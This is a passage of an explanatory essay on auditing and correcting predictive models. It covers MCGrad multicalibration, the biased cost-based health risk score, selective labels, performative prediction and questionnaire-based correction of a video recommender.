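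MCGrad finds and corrects the primary model's errors with gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees in which each new tree reduces the error left by the previous ones. The trees receive the primary model's prediction as an extra input. A tree can then isolate, for example, users under 25 in one country whose prediction was above 0.3, and lower their predictions if they were too high. MCGrad needs no separate search for the worst group, because ordinary training fits the trees to make corrections where they would reduce the loss.

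Correcting one region can introduce errors in another, so MCGrad runs several rounds and feeds each round's predictions into the next. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of 11 public datasets. To choose the number of rounds, MCGrad trains on part of the data and stops when the loss on the rest begins to rise. It then retrains on all the data for that many rounds. If the first round increases the held-out loss, MCGrad leaves the primary model's predictions unchanged.

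Tax and colleagues ran A/B tests of MCGrad on 27 models that were already serving users, sending some live traffic to each existing model and some to a version with MCGrad. The existing models all used Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to convert a model's scores into probabilities. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 models, and those versions replaced the originals. Exact results survive for only four models. On these, a measure of how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones improved by 1.4 to 33.4 per cent.

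This is strong evidence that MCGrad is useful to Meta, but weaker evidence for auditing itself. Platt scaling gives the same correction to everyone with the same score, so it cannot change the order in which a model ranks people, whereas MCGrad can because it adds new trees. The A/B tests do not show whether the primary models would have gained as much from the same trees during ordinary training, which is the kind of comparison Hansen and colleagues made.

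On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. The loss improved for 88.7 per cent of them, but calibration error rose by at least 7.6 per cent in the worst tenth. In a later batch of 65 models, it rose by at least 26 per cent in the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing a model on clearly different populations. MCGrad's check cannot detect that mistake, because its held-out cases come from the training data. Tax and colleagues also warn that the check may not be enough if conditions change after training.

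Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding by Hansen and colleagues that standard calibration methods are often nearly as good. On the public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for isotonic regression, a standard method. The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves a lot to correct, whereas Hansen and colleagues' finding about tabular data concerned neural networks. MCGrad's gains also depended heavily on the amount of data, and were about 3 per cent on a dataset of 11,079 people, 4 per cent on one of 30,000 and 93 per cent on one of 3.2 million. Hansen and colleagues also found that multicalibration works best with plenty of data.

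### When the auditor learns noise

An auditor that searches enough groups will find some that, by luck alone, did better than predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask whether such a group, picked out after the outcomes are known, shows that the model missed something or that those people were just lucky. They address this by limiting the tests in advance to groups that a fairly simple rule could identify from the data. Multiaccuracy Boost also uses fresh cases in every round, but data are often too scarce for that. MCGrad reuses the same training data, so it needs a stopping rule.

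Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, give the first proof that MCGrad's rounds converge on the training data. If each round fits its trees as well as possible, it removes every pattern in the residuals that the trees can describe using the previous round's predictions. Patterns can reappear when the predictions change, but only by an amount limited by the size of that change. The proof therefore tracks how much the predictions change from one round to the next. The smallest change in $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and so does the bound on the multicalibration error, so running four times as many rounds halves the bound. The result assumes that each round comes close to the best possible fit and takes small enough steps. For yes-or-no outcomes, it also assumes that the predicted probabilities stay away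 from 0 and 1.

Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on five public datasets and repeated each test with 20 random splits of the data. Error on the training data kept falling, but on some datasets the held-out error fell at first and then rose again, by up to about a third on the smaller ones. With unscaled updates, held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and at around round six on the two with more than 20,000. They conclude that early stopping on held-out data is necessary.

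Their theory also suggests that the number of rounds should grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so eight times as much data would justify twice as many rounds. Halving the corresponding bound on the error for new cases takes about 64 times as much data. They do not claim this bound is the best possible, and its assumptions do not match their experiments, so held-out data remain the better guide to when to stop.

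Ye and Li also found that early stopping matters because enforcing multicalibration for too long can increase a model's overall error. Their algorithm uses one set of cases to propose corrections and a separate set to identify the worst problem. They prove that, in the long run, the corrected model comes as close to the best possible predictor as the auditor's tests and their combinations allow. For example, an auditor that can only add up simple effects of age and income cannot remove an error that depends on a more complicated interaction between them.

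Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove a guarantee that holds for every test in the collection, whereas earlier work on MCGrad's guarantees covered only the average test. Their method sorts predictions into buckets only once, at the end. It does not necessarily need less data than the standard approach, because each round requires a more expressive learner, which needs more data to avoid overfitting.

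### A clear objective and a fixed target

The auditor's objective in these systems is unusually clear because anyone with the outcome records can calculate a residual, whereas the designers of the military robot had to invent weights for different kinds of harm. It also largely agrees with the primary model's objective, since removing a real pattern from the residuals makes the predictions more accurate. Testing on held-out data can show whether the pattern was real.

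Other ways of auditing for fairness can conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20 per cent chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, as predicted, so an auditor that looks at residuals finds nothing to correct. An auditor that required equal forecasts for dry days in both cities would flag these forecasts, because they gave dry days an 80 per cent chance of rain in the first city and 20 per cent in the second.

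People still have to choose the tolerance, the features the auditor can use, and the population that supplies the cases. In lending, that population leaves out refused applicants.

Multiaccuracy Boost and MCGrad also change only the predictions, not the primary model. They treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so if some of the records are wrong, the auditor will move the predictions towards the errors. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) shows that a modified multiaccuracy algorithm can largely confine the damage to the groups whose records are wrong. That does not help if the records are accurate but measure the wrong outcome for everyone, because the auditor then moves the predictions closer to that outcome.

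## A health risk score that predicted the wrong outcome

Many American health systems used a risk score to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

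### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the scores, the inputs and the objective. They also obtained later records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, which ran from 2013 to 2015 and covered costs, diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure.

The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

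Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The score did not use race as an input. Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients, so their care cost $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Because the score predicted costs accurately, it gave them lower scores. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference in care, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases.

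### An audit of costs would have found little wrong

At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor with these cost data would have judged the score accurate for both groups. Correcting the small differences would have raised Black patients' predicted costs by about 3 or 4 per cent relative to White patients'. Most of the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would have remained, and more cost data would not have helped.

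The researchers found the fault by comparing the score with a different outcome. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from bias in the labels, which are the recorded outcomes a model learns to predict. Comparing the labels with other health outcomes can sometimes help distinguish the two. A program could have made the researchers' comparison, because the hospital had the health records, but someone would first have had to decide that illness mattered and give the program those records.

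### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target, again without race as an input. The table describes the patients in the held-out data whom each model scored at or above the 97th percentile. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
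|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

All three models look reasonably accurate by the usual measures, but the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The 26.7 per cent is still far below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation. The simulation used each patient's race and actual illness to decide whom to swap, information that a model making predictions in advance does not have.

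The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. A new target would therefore direct extra care to sicker patients, but these figures do not measure how much healthier those patients would become.

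Human review had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

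The new target is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions may still underestimate illness in those with poor access to care. The new target also relies on the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues say that producing better labels takes expert knowledge and repeated experiments, so this repair takes more work than adjusting the predictions.

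### When outcomes exist only for some people

The hospital had later health and cost records for patients whether or not they joined the programme. Many auditors have no outcome records for the people a decision excluded, just as lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name.

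Selective labels make some mistakes much easier to find than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company as a graduate student. When a loan officer had approved someone the model would have refused, the repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right. The records could not show who was right when the officer had refused someone the model would have approved.

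Missing outcomes can even reverse a model's ranking. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and 100 of them have a heart problem that an ECG cannot show. Because of symptoms or blood tests, doctors send 80 of those 100 for an invasive test, along with 90 of the other 900. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 300 of them have a heart problem. Doctors test 90 per cent of those 300 and 90 per cent of the other 700.

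| ECG | Ill among tested patients | Ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model that uses only the ECG and is trained only on tested patients will rate a normal ECG as riskier than an abnormal one. An auditor that checks the model on other tested patients will find the same pattern.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this pattern in hospital data. The researchers trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient with the outcome than to one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Among catheterised patients, the AUCs were between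 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, major cardiovascular events within 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which means the models tended to give lower risks to the patients who went on to have these events.

The change of outcome does not seem to explain the drop, because the ECGs still contained useful information. Models trained at a Chinese hospital to predict three types of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same untested patients and the same events. A model trained to predict unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310.

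Schubert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a target that the model's inputs can reveal. However, an ECG model with a narrower target will not be trained to detect unstable angina, which may require symptoms and blood tests as extra inputs. They also tried giving some tested patients more weight, to make the training data resemble the untested group. In simulations, weights based on the true probability of testing prevented the reversal, but calculating them required information that the model did not have. Weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent it.

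Randomisation can recover some of the missing information. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares people making decisions with and without AI advice. Suppose a lender randomly divides 200 applicants equally between two teams of loan officers. The team working alone approves 50 applicants, of whom 45 repay and 5 default. The team with AI advice approves 60, of whom 52 repay and 8 default. Both teams should have started with about the same number of applicants who would repay, so the team with AI advice must have refused about seven fewer of them, though it also had three more defaults. The lender can work this out without knowing how many of the 200 would have repaid.

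The method requires an experiment on real applicants, and it cannot give an exact result for an AI system that would decide alone. If the system would approve 12 people whom the officers refused, any number of them, from 0 to 12, might default. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses existing differences between officers, since a lenient officer may have approved the kind of applicant whom a strict one refuses. This avoids making extra loans to collect data, but it provides no outcomes for applicants whom every officer would refuse.

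### When the prediction changes the outcome

An auditor can also go wrong when it has data on every outcome, because the primary model's predictions may have changed those outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40 per cent risk of falling ill, and a treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is above 30 per cent. Each year, an auditor replaces the estimate with the previous year's rate of illness.

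| Year | Estimated risk | Do doctors treat? | Patients who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |

The first estimate of the risk without treatment was correct. The auditor lowered it because the treatment had worked, and 20 more people fell ill the next year. The auditor's records were accurate and complete, but it compared a prediction about untreated patients with the results of treated ones. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination, which can reduce infections so much that a new risk model makes the vaccine look unnecessary.

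The swings can die down if doctors adjust the treatment gradually. Suppose each percentage point of estimated risk leads to enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point. If $\rho_t$ is the estimate in year $t$, the next estimate is

$$\rho_{t+1} = 0.4 - 0.5\rho_t$$

The estimates start at 40 per cent, move to 20, 30, 25 and 27.5 per cent, and eventually settle at about 26.7. The score is then accurate, so an auditor that checks residuals finds nothing to correct. Yet about 27 patients fall ill each year, compared with 20 in the first year, when treatment was stronger. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating can settle in this way or end up alternating between two values, and argue that neither result is desirable.

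Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces yields the same model. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. A strict treatment cut-off breaks the first condition, because raising an estimate from 29 to 31 per cent triggers treatment.

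A stable model may not have the smallest error either. In one version of their example, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 per cent. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75 per cent, which is exactly right. A prediction of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. This is because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An auditor told to minimise error could therefore select a model whose predictions are too extreme and push the outcome in the direction predicted.

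A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges high interest to an applicant it considers risky, which makes default more likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines the same problem in medicine. If doctors have given a group of patients poor care, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them. Doctors who withhold treatment because of that prediction make those outcomes more likely, and standard accuracy checks can miss the harm.

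The hospital used the score to allocate the care programme. If the programme had made high-scoring patients much healthier, their later health would have been a poor test of the score. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### Keeping some people outside the loop

One remedy is to withhold the score from a random group of patients, called a holdout set, and train the next version on their outcomes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Women in the holdout set would receive ordinary care without the score, so some who needed aspirin might not get it.

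A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more women without the current one. Under their assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen holdout size, the total cost grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$, so it is about four times as high for a population eight times as large. They argue that refusing to use a holdout set is often less ethical than using one, because everyone then depends on an inaccurate score. Patients who received a score but no treatment would not be an adequate substitute. They differ from other patients because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

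A hospital can also pause the intervention or use the control group of a randomised trial. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes a way to use the treatment group as well, by reweighting its patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome without the intervention. This uses more of the trial's data but still requires a trial. Liley and colleagues also discuss modelling the effect of the intervention directly, which is difficult when hospitals have not recorded who received it.

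### Evidence on updating clinical models

Models that are not retrained can also become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. A 2026 simulation, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, compared weekly retraining with no retraining. Weekly retraining reduced the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates from 0.052 to 0.031. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predictions, improved less, from 0.123 to 0.113. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes another simulation, in which retrained models for predicting sepsis did better than fixed ones after disruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

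These results support retraining when conditions change, but they provide little evidence about performative effects. In a simulation on past records, no doctor acts on the new predictions, so they cannot change the outcomes. The same review cites research in which feedback loops made clinical models worse over time. In that work, retraining on the full history was more robust than updating with recent data alone.

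More updating is not always better, even without feedback. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, by Ma, Jia and Zhang, compares ways to update the score between survey waves. When predictions were too high or too low overall and few recent outcomes were available, shifting all the predictions together was more reliable than refitting the whole model. Routine updates could add variability. The paper recommends setting aside a current sample for checking and using the simplest update that corrects the observed error.

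An auditor can also wait until it detects a problem before updating the model. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. Their monitoring procedure prompted one retraining and two smaller recalibrations in six years. The resulting predictions were better calibrated than those of the original model or one retrained every year.

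### What a manufacturer may change without a new review

In the United States, regulation also limits how medical devices that use AI can be updated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of these devices before they go on sale. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future updates in its application. The plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

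The permission covers only what the plan describes. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary of the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, explains that these plans replace the separate authorisations a manufacturer would otherwise need for each significant change. The current version dates from August 2025. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

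Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues criticised a 2019 FDA approach that, as they understood it, let developers update risk models as needed without asking for approval. They feared that biases caused by updating would go unnoticed. The current guidance is stricter than the approach they described, because the FDA sees the planned changes and the tests for them in advance.

If a device used a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, its manufacturer could plan to retrain the score every year on new cost data. Changing the score to predict illness instead of cost would probably need a new review unless the plan had included that change. The plan's tests matter as much as its list of changes. In the example of the 100 patients, the cut from 40 to 20 per cent would pass a test on treated patients but fail one on a holdout set.

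## A video recommender corrected by viewer questionnaires

The fault in the health risk score was discovered because the hospital had records of illness as well as cost. A video platform records what people click on and how long they watch, but these records don't show whether people were glad they watched. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks some viewers in questionnaires. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, January 2026) describes EASQ, a system that uses the viewers' answers to correct Kuaishou's recommendations.

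The primary model is the ranking model, which chooses among candidate videos and learns from behaviour such as clicks and watch time. The auditor is a smaller network that learns from answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" It corrects the ranking model through that model's internal features and training, and never ranks videos for viewers itself.

How much of an item people watch is only a partial indicator of their satisfaction. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than two million survey responses from a commercial recommendation platform in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same share.

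### Fewer than 100 answers per million views

The questionnaire appears at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, and viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". Because it interrupts people, Kuaishou shows it on only about 0.5 per cent of views. Viewers click on fewer than 2 per cent of the questionnaires they see, so a million views produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

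The same million views give the ranking model a million records of behaviour. If these records and the questionnaire answers trained the same parameters in the usual way, the answers would have almost no effect. Giving each answer a very large weight could let a few chance responses abruptly change the model, which Kuaishou retrains continuously.

### A separate path for the answers

EASQ gives the answers their own parameters. Part of the ranking model multiplies the features of a viewer and a video, $x$, by a large matrix $W_0$ to produce an internal representation, $h = W_0x$. EASQ adds a second calculation beside it:

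$$h_{\text{LoRA}} = BAx$$

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a large model by training two narrow matrices, here $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ were a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it would contain a million parameters. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ would contain 16,000 in total, so a small number of questionnaire answers would be more likely to be enough to train them.

The ranking model and the auditor then receive different mixtures:

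$$h_{\text{main}} = h + \text{sg}(h_{\text{LoRA}})$$

$$h_{\text{satis}} = \text{sg}(h) + h_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The abbreviation "sg" means "stop gradient", so a network uses the value in brackets, but its training cannot change the parameters that produced that value. The ranking model can therefore use what $B$ and $A$ learned from the questionnaires without the much larger amount of viewing data overwriting it. Similarly, the auditor can use $h$ without the few questionnaire answers changing $W_0$.

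Each mixture goes to its own group of expert networks, small networks whose outputs the system combines in proportions that depend on the input. The auditor trains on pairs of videos with different questionnaire answers and learns to score the more satisfying one higher. It worked best with fewer experts than the ranking model has, probably because there were too few answers to train more.

### How the preference loss works

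A further training loss acts on the ranking model directly. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a satisfying video $x^+$ and a less satisfying one $x^-$, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right)$$

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^+)}{\pi_\theta(x^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}$$

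Here $\pi_\theta$ is the ranking model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the auditor's score, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The margin $m$ is positive when the ranking model's scores favor the satisfying video more strongly than the auditor's do, and the loss shrinks as $m$ grows. In ordinary DPO the reference is a frozen earlier model, which would soon go out of date as tastes and videos change. EASQ uses the auditor as the reference instead, and this loss updates only the ranking model.

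Suppose a viewer was satisfied with a cooking video and dissatisfied with a prank. The ranking model scores them 0.4 and 0.8, and the auditor scores them 0.6 and 0.3. The margin is −1.39, which gives a loss of 0.765. If training moves the ranking model's scores to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.693, and at 0.8 and 0.2 it falls to 0.659.

The auditor has less influence here than its role as the reference suggests. The viewer's answers determine which video should rise, and the auditor's scores affect only how strongly the loss pushes. If the auditor scored the two videos the wrong way round, at 0.3 and 0.6, the initial push would still favour the cooking video and be only about 6 per cent weaker. The auditor's influence on videos that nobody rated must come largely through $h_{\text{LoRA}}$, which is used in every ranking.

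EASQ adds this preference loss to the ranking model's ordinary loss and the auditor's own, with adjustable weights. Increasing the weight on the preference loss improved the rankings up to a point, then made them worse.

### Earlier designs that fill in the missing answers

Kuaishou had previously worked with researchers at Renmin University on a two-stage system, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) describe in *SAQRec*. They first trained a satisfaction model on questionnaire answers to estimate the answers people would have given about other videos. They then trained the recommender on those estimates as well as on clicks. *SAQRec* compares the satisfaction model to the reward model used to train chatbots.

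Google's system, the one Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues built, alters the reward itself. Engineers call this reward shaping: they modify a reward so that it guides learning better. The recommender's engagement reward, $R^e$, becomes

$$R = R^e \times R^u$$

where $R^u$ depends on the predicted probability that the person would be satisfied. Multiplying by that probability alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The researchers got better results by setting $R^u$ to zero whenever the probability was 0.75 or lower.

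For example, suppose the engagement reward is minutes watched, multiplied by the chance that the video satisfies the viewer. A 10-minute video with a 90 per cent chance would score 9 points and a 20-minute video with a 60 per cent chance would score 12, so the recommender would still rank the longer video higher. The cut-off prevents this by reducing the longer video's score to zero.

In an experiment lasting over a month, Google's version increased five-star survey responses by 0.48 per cent and reduced one- and two-star responses by 1.89 per cent. Likes rose by 0.53 per cent, while dislikes fell by 1.11 per cent and dismissals by 3.03 per cent. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are more persuasive, because the satisfaction model had not used those signals as inputs or training labels.

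Li and colleagues criticise earlier designs for relying on satisfaction models trained offline, or on fixed reward functions, which cannot keep up with new answers. This criticism fits SAQRec's first stage, but it fits Google's system less well, since Google trained the recommender and the satisfaction model together and added new interactions within 24 hours.

Platforms can also estimate missing reactions without a questionnaire. *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a person's reaction to an item from the recorded reactions of similar users, and reduces the reward when even the most similar users are not very similar to that person. This can make the reward more accurate. But if the reward is the share of a video watched, this improves the estimate of watching and gives the recommender no new information about satisfaction.

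Any system that uses a model to predict questionnaire answers is also subject to that model's errors. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts whether viewers would say a video matched their interests, then boosts or demotes the video in the final ranking. It was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for Meta's earlier rule, but more than a third of the videos it classed as good matches were not.

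### EASQ's results

For the offline tests, Li and colleagues rebuilt three alternatives on the same underlying ranking model and compared them with EASQ in two parts of the app. They scored each method on videos that viewers had rated in questionnaires. In the table, "top pick" is the percentage of cases in which a satisfying video came first. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a satisfying video always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

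| Method | Top pick, scenario 1 (%) | Top pick, scenario 2 (%) | Mean reciprocal rank, scenario 1 | Mean reciprocal rank, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers added to ordinary training | 43.8 | 47.0 | 0.602 | 0.628 |
| Extra satisfaction predictor, after Google's design | 44.6 | 44.9 | 0.602 | 0.617 |
| SAQRec | 46.9 | 48.1 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| EASQ | 47.7 | 51.1 | 0.629 | 0.668 |

EASQ did best on 11 of the 12 measures reported. Removing any of its main parts (the LoRA matrices, the multiple experts or the preference loss) made the results worse. Removing the LoRA matrices did the most damage, which fits the idea that they carry most of the auditor's influence.

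The offline margins may be less reliable than they look. In scenario 1, every hit ratio reported for SAQRec and for the simplest alternative is a multiple of 1/32, such as 15/32 and 14/32. The scores could therefore come from as few as 32 cases. If so, the two methods differ by one case on the first measure.

In a much larger live test, Kuaishou used 5.1 per cent of its main traffic for seven days to compare EASQ with its existing ranking model.

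| Measure | Change, scenario 1 (%) | Change, scenario 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929 | +0.531 |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652 | −1.129 |
| Watch time | +0.563 | +0.456 |
| Likes | +0.497 | +0.243 |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177 | +2.052 |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042 | +0.043 |

These changes all go in the direction Kuaishou wanted, and the company has since deployed the system. Li and colleagues call the gains statistically significant but give no margins of error. The existing model lacked EASQ's extra networks, so some of the improvement could come from EASQ being a bigger model. Ten of the paper's 11 authors work for Kuaishou, and the tests used its private data on its own product. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the tests. When Zhang and colleagues wanted to test SAQRec on public data, they found no suitable dataset with questionnaires and had to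 use likes and "hates" instead.

The rise in watch time is hard to interpret. People may have watched longer because the videos suited them better. But the audit exists because watch time sometimes rewards the wrong videos. Since satisfaction and watch time rose together in this test, it does not show what Kuaishou would do if a correction made people more satisfied but less inclined to keep watching.

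### Who answers, and when

People who answer a questionnaire may differ from those who ignore it. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, reports that only about 2 per cent of surveys received a response and that response rates rose with satisfaction. A model trained on those responses would tend to overestimate satisfaction.

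They corrected for this by training a second predictor to estimate each person's chance of responding, then weighting each response by

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{viewer, item, context})}$$

Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 regular viewers and 10,000 newcomers, and 80 per cent of the regulars and 40 per cent of the newcomers are satisfied. If 3 per cent of the regulars and 1 per cent of the newcomers respond, the platform gets 300 responses from regulars and 100 from newcomers, and 70 per cent of the 400 responses are positive. Counting each regular's response about 33 times and each newcomer's 100 times brings the estimate down to the true figure of 60 per cent. This works only if the newcomers who respond are typical. If the unhappy ones swipe away without answering, the estimate will still be too high.

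In Google's live test, the weighting reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was greatest among people who rarely responded, while the most responsive group did slightly worse. In SAQRec, similar weights raised the share of tests in which the video a person clicked next ranked first among 100 candidates from 35.2 to 36.4 per cent.

EASQ has no such weights. Its training compares pairs of videos, so a general excess of "Satisfied" answers should affect it less than it would affect a model that estimates the share of satisfied viewers, but the pairs still come only from people who answer the questionnaire.

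EASQ also misses viewers who leave early, because its question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that people would have seen enough to judge. But in a longer video, seven seconds may be too soon to discover that the promised ending never comes. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Meta survey that also asked about videos people had skipped, because it sampled recommendations at random.

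The wording of a questionnaire determines which faults an auditor can find. Someone might enjoy a video and still think it unsuitable, which EASQ's single question would miss. TikTok runs a satisfaction survey and a separate survey that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform, with reasons such as violence or sexual content. According to *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), adding predictions from these surveys to the ranking reduced reports by 1.75 per cent and dislikes by 2.57 per cent after launch.

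### One video or time well spent

Li and colleagues defend their questionnaire by showing that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less than usual with those they call unsatisfying. This shows that the answers are not random, but it only weakly supports the larger claim that the answers measure true satisfaction, because the check relies on the same kind of behaviour that the questionnaire is supposed to correct.

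Bakhshi and colleagues instead tested whether a viewer's answer about one video helps predict if that viewer will return the next day. They tried three questions, with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses each, from 18 countries. A model using only behaviour and background data was right 78.0 per cent of the time. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left accuracy at 78.0 per cent, and adding answers to a question about matching interests raised it only to 78.2 per cent. Adding answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised it to 83.0 per cent.

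That makes the third question useful to a company that wants people to return, but not necessarily a better measure of time well spent, since people also return to apps they wish they used less. The "worth your time" answers may have failed to predict returning because returning is different from finding something worthwhile. Predicting next-day visits, even accurately, therefore doesn't test EASQ's central claim.

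A direct test would be to ask people at the end of a session, or a week later, whether they were glad of the time they spent, and compare the replies with their answers about individual videos. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question covers only a single recommendation, not the whole session. EASQ has the same limitation, because a viewer can be satisfied with each of 40 short videos and still regret having watched for an hour.

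## Language models that rewrite a reward function after each training run

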